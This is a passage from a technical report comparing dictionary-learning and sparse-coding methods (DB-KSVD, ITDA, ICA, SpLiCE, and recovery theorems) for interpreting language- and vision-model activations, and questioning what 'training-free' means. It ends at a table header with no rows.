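Part of the saving comes from a shortcut in matching pursuit that leaves its output unchanged apart from rounding. When the solver subtracts ⟨r, dⱼ⟩dⱼ from the residual r, the correlations Dᵀr fall by ⟨r, dⱼ⟩Dᵀdⱼ. Dᵀdⱼ is a column of DᵀD, which is the same for every activation, so the program computes DᵀD once per round. Each later step then needs only a search for the largest correlation and one vector subtraction.

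The other changes do affect the output. DB-KSVD updates as many atoms at once as there are threads, all from the same copy of the dictionary, whereas in the original method each update takes account of the one before. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures are not mathematically equivalent, though they saw no significant slowdown in convergence. DB-KSVD also uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations in each of its 40 rounds, and it finds each singular vector with an iterative routine at a loose tolerance.

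Someone who wanted to reproduce a DB-KSVD dictionary exactly would need to know:

- the random starting atoms, whose entries come from a uniform distribution before rescaling
- the order of the atom updates, which the program shuffles anew each time
- the number of threads, the batch size and the order of the activations
- the number of rounds and the tolerance for the singular vectors
- the number of atoms and the number active per activation, as for a TopK SAE.

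Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with published SAEs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, using layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The six tests measured the following:

- how much of the language model's performance survives reconstruction
- how well another language model can describe the atoms
- feature absorption
- sparse probing
- the removal of spurious correlations
- how well the atoms separate different attributes of the same thing.

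With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD outperformed the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automated descriptions and one sparse-probing setting. It roughly matched newer SAE types, except on descriptions. With 16,384 atoms, it had much better absorption scores than almost all the SAEs.

Two quite different ways of optimizing achieved similar scores, which Valentin and colleagues take as a sign that both may be close to the limit for a problem of this size. That is possible, but similar scores do not imply similar atoms. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed presumably also score about the same, yet Paulo and Belrose found that such pairs can share fewer than half of their features. Valentin and colleagues do not match the atoms of DB-KSVD with those of an SAE, and they report no test of DB-KSVD with different seeds, so there is no reason yet to assume that it is more reproducible than an SAE.

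The learned dictionaries with 4,096 atoms also contained a noticeable number of redundant atoms, each almost identical to another, especially when few atoms were active at a time.

To reduce the overlap, Valentin and colleagues borrowed an idea from Matryoshka SAEs. They divided the atoms into groups of increasing size, fitted the first group to the activations, and fitted each later group to what the earlier ones had left unexplained. With 4,096 atoms, this greatly reduced the overlap and improved both the descriptions and absorption, but slightly worsened the results of two other tests. With 16,384 atoms, the ungrouped version already had relatively little overlap, and grouping no longer clearly improved the descriptions.

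A comparison on DINOv2 better isolates the effect of the dictionaries because it used matching pursuit to code activations with both the DB-KSVD and SAE dictionaries. For the larger DINOv2 model with 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and the SAE 79.4%. When a classifier could use only one feature per image category, the SAE was more accurate, at 0.932 against 0.893. The SAE wasn't trained with matching pursuit, which may have hurt its reconstruction. Still, the MP-SAE test showed the same trade-off between reconstruction and probing.

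### ITDA: storing what fits badly

ITDA never adjusts its atoms. Leask and colleagues start with a small dictionary of common activations and go through the data once. For each new activation x, they compute a sparse code with the current dictionary and measure the squared error. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, they rescale x to length 1 and add it as a new atom. The threshold determines the size of the dictionary, which the user of an SAE chooses directly.

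They describe the construction as deterministic. That is accurate in the sense that the same activations in the same order, with the same settings and starting atoms, give the same dictionary. It doesn't mean that the set of activations alone determines the result. (Their algorithm listing also allows a random sample as the starting dictionary, in which case there is a seed after all.)

The three activations e1, e2 and s = (1,1,0) are enough to show the dependence. The dictionary starts empty, and the solver can take up to two steps. The atom made from s is u = s/√2.

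| Order of activations | Solver | Threshold τ | Final dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2, s | either | 0.1 | e1, e2 |
| s, e1, e2 | matching pursuit | 0.1 | u, e1, e2 |
| s, e1, e2 | OMP | 0.1 | u, e1 |
| s, e1, e2 | matching pursuit | 0.6 | u |

In the first row, s arrives last and the existing atoms reconstruct it exactly. In the other rows, s arrives first and becomes an atom, although it is a sum of two simpler activations. The middle rows differ because e2 equals √2·u − e1. OMP finds this combination, but two steps of matching pursuit leave a squared error of 0.25. This difference could matter in practice because Leask and colleagues describe matching pursuit in their text but name OMP in the algorithm listing.

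Leask and colleagues process activations in batches. Two near-identical activations in the same batch can both become atoms, so the researchers remove duplicates afterwards. For comparisons with SAEs, they also cut the dictionary to a fixed size. They expect that the order of the data could be very important for language models, but they leave this to future work and report no comparison of ITDAs built from reordered data.

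The example also points to a more basic limitation. If an activation is a sum of several features, as the sparse model assumes, an ITDA atom is usually a sum of features too. ITDA can store a feature on its own only if some activation contains little else.

In return, every atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. The label can be misleading. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, one atom came from the word "a", but the texts that activated it most were about helping students with homework.

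Leask and colleagues say that training an ITDA takes about 1% of the time and 1% of the data needed for an SAE. Their token counts support the data figure, since ITDAs reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had used hundreds of millions. The time saving seems to vary. On GPT-2 Small, an ITDA took eight minutes on average and an SAE took between two and eight hours, so the ITDA needed about 2% to 7% of the time. The method uses little enough compute that they could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer graphics card.

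On two small Pythia models, ITDAs preserved more of the language model's performance than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2 2B, they did substantially worse than the available SAEs. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since the ITDAs had already stopped improving. Leask and colleagues suggest ITDA for very large models or for studies that need many dictionaries, but do not recommend replacing SAEs where good ones exist.

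One such study gives an indirect clue about stability. Each atom is labeled with a prompt-token pair, so one can count the labels two dictionaries share, even if they come from different language models. For copies of GPT-2 that differed in their random starts, the number of shared labels divided by the number found in at least one of the two dictionaries was between 0.56 and 0.59. If the dictionaries are equally large, each shares about 73% of its atoms with the other. Between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the ratio was 0.46 to 0.47. So changing the activations changes only part of the selection. These figures reflect differences between language models, and reordering the data for a single model could produce more or less overlap.

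### ICA Lens: searching for the least Gaussian directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each activation as a mixture of statistically independent quantities and estimates those quantities. It begins by whitening the activations, which means subtracting their average and rotating and stretching the space until the variance is 1 in every direction. Variance then no longer distinguishes one direction from another, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, that is, least like a bell curve.

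The link to sparse features is easiest to see with a measure called excess kurtosis. For a quantity with average 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. Let a feature be absent with probability 1 − p and otherwise equal to 1/√p or −1/√p, with equal chances. Its variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, or 97 when the feature is present in one input in a hundred. Now take two such features, independent of each other, on perpendicular directions. Along a direction at angle θ to the first, the excess kurtosis is

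97 · (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is 97 along either feature and falls to 48.5 halfway between them. A mixture of independent features is closer to Gaussian than the features themselves, so searching for the least Gaussian directions recovers the features.

FastICA, the standard algorithm, starts with random directions and improves them by a fixed-point iteration. For a whitened activation z and a current direction w, each step computes

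w ← mean[z · tanh⟨w, z⟩] − mean[1 − tanh²⟨w, z⟩] · w,

where the means run over all activations. It then makes the directions perpendicular to each other and rescales them to length 1. The tanh comes from a measure of non-Gaussianity that depends less on extreme values than kurtosis does. There is no step size to tune, but there is a random start, a stopping rule and an objective that may have several local optima. ICA is therefore an optimization in much the same sense as SAE training, only with far fewer settings.

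Liu and Han found that FastICA often failed to converge when fitted to language-model activations, because a few extremely long activations dominate the averages and a few directions keep oscillating after the rest have stopped. Ordinary FastICA accepts a fit only if every direction has stopped moving. Liu and Han instead rescaled every activation to length 1 before whitening and accepted a fit if 95% of the directions had converged, marking the others as unstable. The table gives the number of layers accepted, out of 12, for GPT-2 Small with one million activations.

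| Activations | All directions must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 2 | 6 |
| Rescaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

The layers that still fail are retried with half as many directions. Most of the improvement from 2 passing layers to 10 comes from the rescaling, which discards any information in an activation's length. The last two layers pass because the standard is looser.

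Acceptance shows only that the iteration has nearly stopped, not that its directions are reliable. With both changes, 9 layers were accepted using 1,000 activations, almost as many as with a million, although 1,000 points are very few for estimating 768 directions. With 3,000 activations, only 5 layers were accepted.

ICA cannot produce an overcomplete dictionary, because its directions have to be perpendicular in the whitened space. If a network used the four atoms of the running example, ICA could return at most three directions. Liu and Han acknowledge this limit and present ICA as a quick first look at a layer rather than a replacement for SAEs.

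With a dictionary of exactly d independent atoms, each activation has a unique exact code that a single matrix multiplication computes. Unlike with an overcomplete dictionary, there is no sparse coding problem to solve. However, the code is not sparse. Nearly all of the d coefficients are nonzero, and a person reading the code looks only at the largest.

Even so, the directions did well on SAEBench. Liu and Han tested two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs with many more atoms, and it consistently outperformed ITDA and principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance. In one layer of Gemma, it also outperformed Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries.

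A second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures how selectively one can remove a concept. It trains a classifier for each of several topics, deletes the features most associated with one topic, and checks whether that topic's classifier gets worse by more than the others. ICA outperformed the SAEs when the test deleted a small or moderate number of features. With larger deletions the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better, probably because ICA has far fewer features, so deleting the same number removes a much larger share of them. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

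To check whether people could interpret the directions, annotators looked at 150 random directions that had settled and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those labels on new prompts and fully supported 121 and partly supported the other 6. The results are encouraging, but the sample left out the directions that had not settled.

Liu and Han do not appear to have refitted a layer from a different random start, which would be the obvious counterpart to the seed tests for SAEs. The nearest evidence comes from word and text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole words or passages:

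- Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA ten times on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words per language. They grouped similar directions from different runs into 300 clusters and scored each cluster by the average similarity within it minus the average similarity to everything outside. Only 118 clusters scored above 0.8 for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese.
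- *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) compared two runs on 512-dimensional word vectors. A large proportion of the directions in one run correlated strongly with exactly one direction in the other.
- *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) fitted ICA from eight starting points on embeddings from four text models. The main directions it was interested in correlated strongly across runs.

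These results are less contradictory than they look, because a score of 0.8 over ten runs is a much stricter requirement than a strong correlation between two. About 39% of the directions in the English data met it. Runs from different starts therefore seem to share a core of directions and differ on many of the rest, much as SAE runs do. Li and colleagues also tried ICA on context-dependent word vectors from the language model BERT, but it did not converge, which they attribute mainly to a lack of data. Results for fixed word vectors may not carry over to the activations of a language model.

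### SpLiCE: choosing the dictionary in advance

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) build the dictionary from words instead of fitting it to activations. Their method is for CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space so that a picture and its caption end up close together. Each atom is CLIP's vector for a word or a two-word phrase, so an image's sparse code is a short weighted list of words and phrases whose meanings are already known.

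The word list comes from the captions in LAION-400M, an image dataset used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out sexually explicit and similar material, then took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They removed terms until no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped phrases whose vector was close to the average of the vectors for their two words.

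CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so no nonnegative combination of raw word vectors fits an image well. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, then rescaling the results to length 1.

The remaining problem is sparse coding with a known dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) formulates it as a lasso, with the image vector as the activation and the word vectors as the atoms. Bhalla and colleagues also require the coefficients to be nonnegative, reasoning that a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

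The problem is convex, so there is no random seed to vary, and different solvers should agree to within their tolerances if the word vectors are in general position. The arbitrary choices are in the preparation: which captions supply the words, how many words to keep, where to set the similarity limit, which of two near-synonyms to drop, which images to average, and how large to make λ.

Removing a word from the vocabulary can also change the weights on the remaining words. Suppose the atoms of the running example are four words and the image is x = (1,1,0), the sum of e1 and e2. If the vocabulary lacks e2, the best nonnegative code with λ close to zero is about 0.5·e1 + 0.87·d4. The solver adds d4, which had no part in producing the image, because it overlaps with e2. A second run would return the same code, since it is the unique optimum for this dictionary, so a test of SpLiCE's stability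 should vary the word list.

The similarity limit of 0.9 does little to prevent such substitutions. Vectors at that limit are only about 26 degrees apart. For a dictionary with a mutual coherence of 0.9, the recovery theorem for basis pursuit guarantees recovery only when one atom is active, but Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 active atoms.

They also tested whether an image's vector is close to a sum of the vectors of its parts. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the vector of the combined picture by a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 they expected from an average. But the cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was only about 0.76, which leaves roughly 40% of the squared length unexplained. For pairs of captions, the similarity was 0.88.

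SpLiCE has a similar shortfall: CLIP classifies images almost as accurately from the word codes as from the original vectors, but the reconstructed vectors are not very close to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture an image's meaning and miss features such as lighting or camera angle. That may be right, but the missing part could also include meaning that the classification tasks do not need or that no word on the list expresses.

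The approach requires word vectors in the same space as the activations. CLIP's text encoder provides them directly, but for a middle layer of an ordinary language model, a researcher would first have to choose a vector to represent each word.

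## Dictionary learning that comes with guarantees

Most of the recovery guarantees so far assume the dictionary is known. Since 2012, researchers have also proved that some efficient algorithms recover an unknown dictionary, in one case by solving a non-convex problem. These proofs assume the activations come from a random model, and they restrict the shape of the dictionary, the number of active atoms or both. Other work rewrites dictionary learning or network training as a convex problem, but one that is far too large or too hard to solve for language-model activations.

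### A square dictionary from linear programs

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assume that D is square (m = d) and invertible, and that every activation is an exact combination of atoms. If the columns of X are N activations and the columns of Z are their codes, then X = DZ. They also assume that each entry of Z is nonzero with probability θ, independently of the others, and that the nonzero values come from a symmetric distribution such as the normal.

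Spielman and colleagues look for the rows of Z, where row i lists how strongly atom i is present in each activation. Because D is invertible, each row of Z is a weighted sum wᵀX of the rows of X. Mixing two rows of Z usually gives more nonzero entries than either row has, so the rows of Z should be the sparsest nonzero weighted sums of the rows of X. They prove that this holds with high probability if θ is small enough and N is at least a constant times d log d.

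For example, take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and five activations with codes (1,0), (2,0), (0,1), (0,2) and (1,1). The rows of X are

(1, 2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6) and (0, 0, 0.8, 1.6, 0.8).

Subtracting 0.75 times the second row from the first gives (1, 2, 0, 0, 1), the first row of Z. Multiplying the second row by 1.25 gives (0, 0, 1, 2, 1), the other row of Z. Apart from multiples of these two, every nonzero combination of the rows has at least four nonzero entries.

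As in basis pursuit, the method replaces the count of nonzeros with a sum of absolute values:

minimize ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to ⟨w, r⟩ = 1.

This is a linear program. The vector r is one of the activations, and the constraint rules out w = 0. With r = (1, 0), the solution is w = (1, −0.75), which gives the first row of Z. With r = (1.6, 0.8), which contains both atoms equally, the two rows of Z are equally good solutions, and so is every weighted average of them. The program works best when one atom in r is clearly stronger than the others. A second version of the method therefore uses the sum of two activations as r, which often makes one atom stronger than the rest. Adding (1, 0) to (1.6, 0.8) gives a vector with the code (2, 1), and the program again returns a multiple of the first row.

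The full algorithm solves one such program for every activation or pair of activations, keeps the d sparsest independent rows, and computes D from them. With high probability it recovers D and Z exactly, except for order and scale, if the average number of active atoms is between 2 and a constant times √d and N is at least a constant times d² log² d. The upper limit on active atoms is close to the best possible for this method, because with more than about √(d log d) active atoms, a dense mixture of rows has a smaller sum than any single row, and the program returns the mixture.

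The linear programs avoid poor local optima. In simulations with 10 to 60 dimensions, K-SVD and another standard learning method sometimes got stuck in them, even when the codes were fairly sparse and the researchers kept the best of five random starts.

### A non-convex problem with no bad minima

In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) also study square, invertible ("complete") dictionaries, but their guarantee allows far more active atoms. They keep nearly the same model of the data, with normally distributed nonzero coefficients. They first whiten the activations, much as ICA does, which makes the atoms almost perpendicular. They then look for a unit vector q that minimizes the average of |⟨q, x⟩| over the activations x, using a log cosh function to smooth the absolute value. Requiring q to have length 1 makes the problem non-convex.

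In two dimensions the reason it still works is easy to see. Suppose the atoms are e1 and e2, and each activation contains just one of them, equally often and equally strongly. For q = (cos φ, sin φ), the average is proportional to

|cos φ| + |sin φ|.

This equals 1 at e1, e2 and their negatives, and rises to 1.41 halfway between neighboring points. Those four points are the only local minima, and each is a true atom, up to sign. The starting point determines which atom the search finds first.

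Sun and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, with enough data, the objective has exactly 2d local minima after whitening, one near each atom and one near its negative. At every saddle point, the objective curves downward in some direction. A companion paper gives an algorithm that uses this curvature to escape saddle points and reach a local minimum from any starting point. Repeating the search finds the remaining atoms. The guarantee holds when up to a third of the atoms are active on average.

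However, with a fixed fraction of active atoms, the theorem requires the number of samples N to grow at least as fast as d⁹, though Sun and colleagues think a better proof could reduce this.

Their experiment on photographs is more encouraging. They cut each image into 4,096 patches of 64 pixels and learned an orthogonal dictionary from 100 random starts, alternating between soft thresholding and a singular value decomposition. The final objective values differed by less than 0.1%. Real data can therefore behave as well as the random model, although the atoms may still have differed between runs.

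ICA Lens is also closely related, since the tanh in the FastICA update is the derivative of log cosh. But the theorem covers a different algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that FastICA finds the right directions from any starting point.

### Computing a good start for an overcomplete dictionary

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* handles dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, provided that their mutual coherence μ is low. Unlike K-SVD, its algorithm doesn't need a current guess at the dictionary to decide which activations contain an atom. It works this out from the activations themselves, then estimates the atoms:

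- Compare. It computes the inner product of every pair of activations. If two activations share no atom, only small overlaps contribute, and with high probability the total stays below 1/2.
- Group. It links pairs with larger inner products. A link means that two activations share some atom, without showing which one. Three activations that share the same atom have many neighbours in common, so the algorithm can use triples to collect all the activations that contain a given atom. Each activation ends up in several groups.
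- Estimate. It takes the leading singular vector of each group as a first version of the shared atom, much as a K-SVD update does.
- Refine. Starting from these estimates, it alternates between updating the codes and updating the atoms, and converges quickly to the true dictionary.

The theorem allows at most a constant times the smaller of 1/(μ log d) and m^(2/5) active atoms. All atoms must occur about equally often, and any three may occur together at most a constant factor more often than by chance. Nonzero coefficients must average to zero and have similar sizes. The algorithm also tolerates random noise if it has more data. A second theorem relaxes the conditions on coefficients and joint occurrence, but allows only about d^(1/4) active atoms.

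The table shows roughly what the three guarantees would require for activations with 768 entries. The theorems contain unspecified constants, which the table sets to 1, so the true numbers could be much less favourable.

| Dictionary | Method | Active atoms allowed | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 atoms | Linear programs | 28 | 26 million |
| 768 atoms | Search for directions | 256 | over 10²⁶ |
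| 4,096 atoms, overlaps as small as possible | Grouping and refinement | 4 | 9 million |

SAEs for language models often train on billions of activations, so two of the three data requirements are realistic. But the two methods with those requirements allow fewer active atoms than the 32 or 40 common in SAEs.

*Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves a more limited result for a ReLU autoencoder whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. The average gradient of the squared error becomes negligible near the true dictionary as the number of atoms grows. Training that gets close to the true atoms would therefore tend to stay there, but the theorem doesn't show that training gets there. The paper's simulations also use much sparser codes than a language-model SAE, with only about two of 4,096 atoms active.

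### Making dictionary learning convex

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, rewrites the SAE objective with a sum-of-coefficients penalty and lets the codes Z take any nonnegative values. The best dictionary D for given codes has an explicit formula, and substituting it leaves an objective in Z alone. This objective depends on Z only through Q = ZᵀZ, the matrix of inner products between the codes of different activations, and is convex in Q.

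Using Q removes the problem of reordered atoms. The two exact solutions in the earlier example, which differ only in the order of their atoms, both have the identity matrix as their Q, so averaging their Qs gives the identity matrix again.

The remaining obstacle is that Q must equal AᵀA for some nonnegative matrix A with at most m rows, and the limit on rows makes the set of allowed Q non-convex. The limit has no effect once m is at least N(N+1)/2, so the problem is convex for very wide dictionaries, but a million activations would require about 500 billion atoms. Even then the problem would not be easy, because deciding whether Q can be written in this form is NP-hard.

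The optimum for a very wide dictionary is also useless for interpretation. As in the earlier example of two merged features, one atom along the weighted sum of two others needs a smaller coefficient than the sum of theirs. With enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can therefore give every activation its own atom. Proving that such a dictionary has the lowest possible loss would not show whether it contains the network's features.

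Dorrell derives a test for global optimality from the same idea. Suppose the loss is ‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, and we add an atom along the residual r of one activation, with a small coefficient h. The error falls by about 2h‖r‖ and the penalty rises by 2λh, so the loss falls only if ‖r‖ is greater than λ. If a dictionary is locally optimal and no residual is longer than λ, the dictionary is globally optimal, and no wider dictionary can achieve a lower loss.

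The test is easy to run, but it can certify only dictionaries that use one atom at a time. By the lasso's optimality conditions, each active atom has inner product λ with the residual. If two different atoms are active, the residual cannot point along both, so it must be longer than λ and the test fails.

### Making network training convex

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with a single output. These networks are trained to predict a given number for each input, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

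Their reformulation relies on each neuron's activation pattern, the set of training inputs on which it fires. If we fix the pattern, the neuron's output on the training data is a linear function of its weights. Pilanci and Ergen list every possible pattern, give each one its own weight vectors, and add linear inequalities that force those weights to produce the pattern. The penalty becomes the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors, which sets many of them to zero, much as the lasso does with coefficients. The resulting problem is convex and has the same minimum as the original training problem if the network has enough neurons. A simple formula converts its solution into network weights. The solution need not be unique, because we can split a neuron in two without changing the output or the penalty.

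The problem is hard to solve because there can be so many patterns. N inputs in two dimensions have at most 2N patterns, so a million inputs have at most two million. In 768 dimensions, a million inputs in general position have more than 10²⁷⁰⁰. The computation required grows polynomially with the number of inputs if the dimension is fixed, but exponentially with the dimension. Sampling some of the patterns makes the problem manageable, and Pilanci and Ergen report that this often works better than ordinary training, but it no longer guarantees a global optimum.

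An autoencoder has one output for each entry of the activation, which makes the problem harder. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) shows that training a two-layer network with several outputs is equivalent to a copositive program, a type of convex problem that is NP-hard in general. The paper's algorithms for finding the global minimum take time exponential in the dimension. Both papers penalize the weights, whereas an SAE penalizes the codes, so even a fast algorithm wouldn't directly solve SAE training.

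These reformulations can nevertheless extend recovery guarantees from sparse coding to neural networks. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) treat the training inputs, filtered by each activation pattern, as a fixed dictionary and the network's weights as the sparse code. They prove that iterative hard thresholding, which alternates between taking a gradient step and keeping only the largest entries, recovers the weights with high probability. The proof assumes that the inputs are random Gaussian and that a sparse two-layer network with one output generated the training targets.

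### Do language-model activations fit the assumptions?

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because many concepts form hierarchies, as when "Labrador" implies "dog". If "dog" is present in 1% of inputs, the two features occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance. The theorem for overcomplete dictionaries allows features to occur together more often than chance only by a constant factor, but in a strict hierarchy that factor grows as individual features become rarer. Sun and colleagues found in small examples that their landscape kept its shape when the sizes of the coefficients were correlated, but in those examples each atom was still active independently of the others.

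A hierarchy among features can also make the true dictionary suboptimal. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "labrador", so that labradors produce the activation a + b and other dogs produce a. With the true atoms, the coefficients add up to 2 for labradors and 1 for other dogs. Replacing b with (a + b)/√2 reduces the sum for labradors to 1.41 and leaves the other unchanged. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is, unless the two point in the same direction. A perfect optimizer would therefore miss such features even if the network used them.

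Dorrell's conditions don't assume any model of the data, so researchers can check them on real SAEs. In an SAE trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, no pair among about 3,700 features violated them. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to distant layers, to French and German text, and to code. Violations are a useful sign that an SAE no longer suits its data, but passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

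Low coherence is harder to judge because the theorem assumes it of the true atoms. Learned dictionaries often contain near-duplicate atoms, which would violate the assumption, but these could be a product of training. Exact sparsity fits poorly, since the SAEs described earlier leave part of a typical activation unexplained and Spielman and colleagues allow no error. The theorem for overcomplete dictionaries allows random noise, but an SAE's error probably includes rare or weak features. The three main recovery theorems also assume that coefficients average to zero, whereas most SAEs allow only nonnegative ones.

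Classical solvers and learned dictionaries both have recovery theorems, so guarantees don't cleanly separate the two. Neither kind of theorem covers a typical language-model SAE, and some classical methods, such as K-SVD, have no general guarantee of finding the true dictionary.

Convex solvers have one practical advantage, the optimality certificate. No comparable check is available for a learned dictionary of ordinary width. A solver's recovery theorem also assumes that D is the true dictionary, and running basis pursuit on a D that comes from an SAE does not prove that assumption.

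## Whether "training-free" names a real category

Even if guarantees don't separate solvers from learned dictionaries, "training-free" could still mark some other division. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* uses the term for a method that reads features from the signs of an activation's entries, with "no optimization and no GPU-days". It doesn't define the term in general, and researchers who write "training-light" or "zero training FLOPs" don't define those terms either. The four definitions below are this report's own, based on how people use such terms.

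### Four candidate definitions

The narrowest definition is that a training-free method uses no gradient descent. Liu and Han seem to mean something like this. The definition wrongly excludes iterative soft thresholding, because half of each step is gradient descent. That solver works on one activation with a dictionary it is given, and it learns nothing that it could apply to the next activation. O'Neill and Klindt assign zero training FLOPs to a solver that is also a gradient method. K-SVD would count as training-free under this definition, but it revises its atoms over many rounds to fit a large set of activations, which is training in any ordinary sense.

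Banning all iteration gives odder results. It rules out OMP, which repeats its selection step k times, but allows the encoder of a fully trained SAE, which codes an activation in one multiplication. Whether a method iterates can also depend on its step size. For the dictionary e1, e2, e3 with λ = 0.25 and x = (1,1,0), iterative soft thresholding with a step size of 1 reaches the exact lasso solution, (0.75, 0.75, 0), in its first step. With a step size of 1/2, the first two coefficients go through 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.656, halving the distance to 0.75 each time. Both runs solve the same problem, so it would be strange to call only one of them training-free.

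Under a third definition, which is probably how most readers would understand the term, a training-free method estimates nothing from data. This excludes K-SVD, ITDA and ICA, which all build their directions from activations. It also excludes SpLiCE, because although Bhalla and colleagues take their dictionary from a word list, they centre the image vectors with an average estimated on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* makes the more modest claim that SpLiCE doesn't require retraining the feature extractor. That is accurate, but SAEs don't require retraining the network they explain either.

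Bag of Dims fails the third definition as well, despite its subtitle. It has no dictionary to learn, because it uses the entries of the activation as they are. To find a feature such as "animal", Nalagatla runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of each entry at one layer. He then compares 50 hand-picked animal tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. If p is the share of animal tokens that are positive at some entry, and q the share of other tokens, that entry scores

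(1 + |p − q|) / 2.

The feature consists of all entries that score at least 0.75, each with the sign typical of animals. A new token matches the feature to the extent that its signs agree with those of the feature.

This method uses only counting and arithmetic, so it is a closed form on any reading, but it still estimates the feature from labelled examples. Suppose 40% of the other tokens are positive at some entry. If 45 of the 50 animals are positive there, the entry scores 0.75 and joins the feature, but if only 44 are, it scores 0.74 and is left out. Replacing one animal on the list with another can therefore change the feature. Nalagatla also chose the layer for each model by checking which one separated the categories best.

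The fourth definition allows any amount of earlier work on the dictionary and requires only that the method fit nothing further. O'Neill and Klindt's accounting follows this definition, which treats all the classical solvers alike. The definition is awkward for the MP-SAE of Costa and colleagues, which has no encoder weights of its own. Somebody who downloads the finished dictionary and runs matching pursuit with it is using a training-free method, while the person who trained the dictionary is not, although both get the same codes. The definition is consistent, but it classifies one stage of the work rather than the whole method.

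### Why determinism is not enough

Perhaps people want a training-free method to give the same answer every time. Leask and colleagues emphasize that they construct ITDA dictionaries deterministically, whereas an earlier method drew its reference activations at random.

SAE training is deterministic in the same sense. A formula computes the "random" starting weights from the seed. Once the seed, the settings and the order of the activations are fixed, each step of stochastic gradient descent is ordinary arithmetic on the result of the previous step.

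In practice that arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable, because computers round. The 32-bit numbers common in GPU work hold about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and for some operations it adds the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs with the same seed can then differ in the last digits of a gradient. PyTorch, a common library for training networks, has settings that force repeatable operations, but these are often slower. Even with these settings, another GPU model or software version may round differently.

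Training can amplify these differences. If two atoms are nearly tied for the last place in a TopK code, rounding may determine which one receives a gradient, and every later step then starts from slightly different weights. The seed experiments described earlier varied the starting weights, so they don't show how far two runs with the same seed would diverge. Rounding can also settle a near-tie in OMP, but it affects only that one activation.

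A more basic problem is that determinism is too easy to get. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which introduced the archetypal design, reports that "mere reruns" of SAE training lead to inconsistent interpretations. Fixing the seed would make the reruns agree, but only because they would all use the same arbitrary seed.

The useful property is that the output stays the same when arbitrary choices change. A choice is arbitrary when the researcher has no reason to prefer one option over another, as with the seed, the order of the data or the numbering of the atoms. Barez and colleagues report that SAE training is sensitive to initialization, sparsity strength and decoder normalization. Only initialization is arbitrary in this sense. The other two are modelling decisions, and a method's output may reasonably change with them.

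Nelson and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses. They ignore the order and signs of atoms when they compare runs, but their definition doesn't specify how large the remaining differences may be, so it is informative only when the tolerance is small.

A method can be stable and still find the wrong features. Bag of Dims uses the entries of an activation as its directions, and these don't depend on any seed or data order that the interpretability researcher chooses. They would be just as stable if they meant nothing. But Nalagatla has evidence that they mean something. For example, flipping a feature's signs during a forward pass suppressed the corresponding concept in four language models, while flipping an unrelated set of entries did not.

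### The methods side by side

For thresholding, basis pursuit and OMP, the table describes the code each method returns for a given dictionary. For the other four methods, it describes the dictionary, except in the last column, which shows whether one activation's code depends on other activations once the dictionary is fixed.

| Method | Explicit formula | Finite procedure | Optimality certificate | Recovery guarantee | Depends on start or data order | Code depends on other inputs |
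|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
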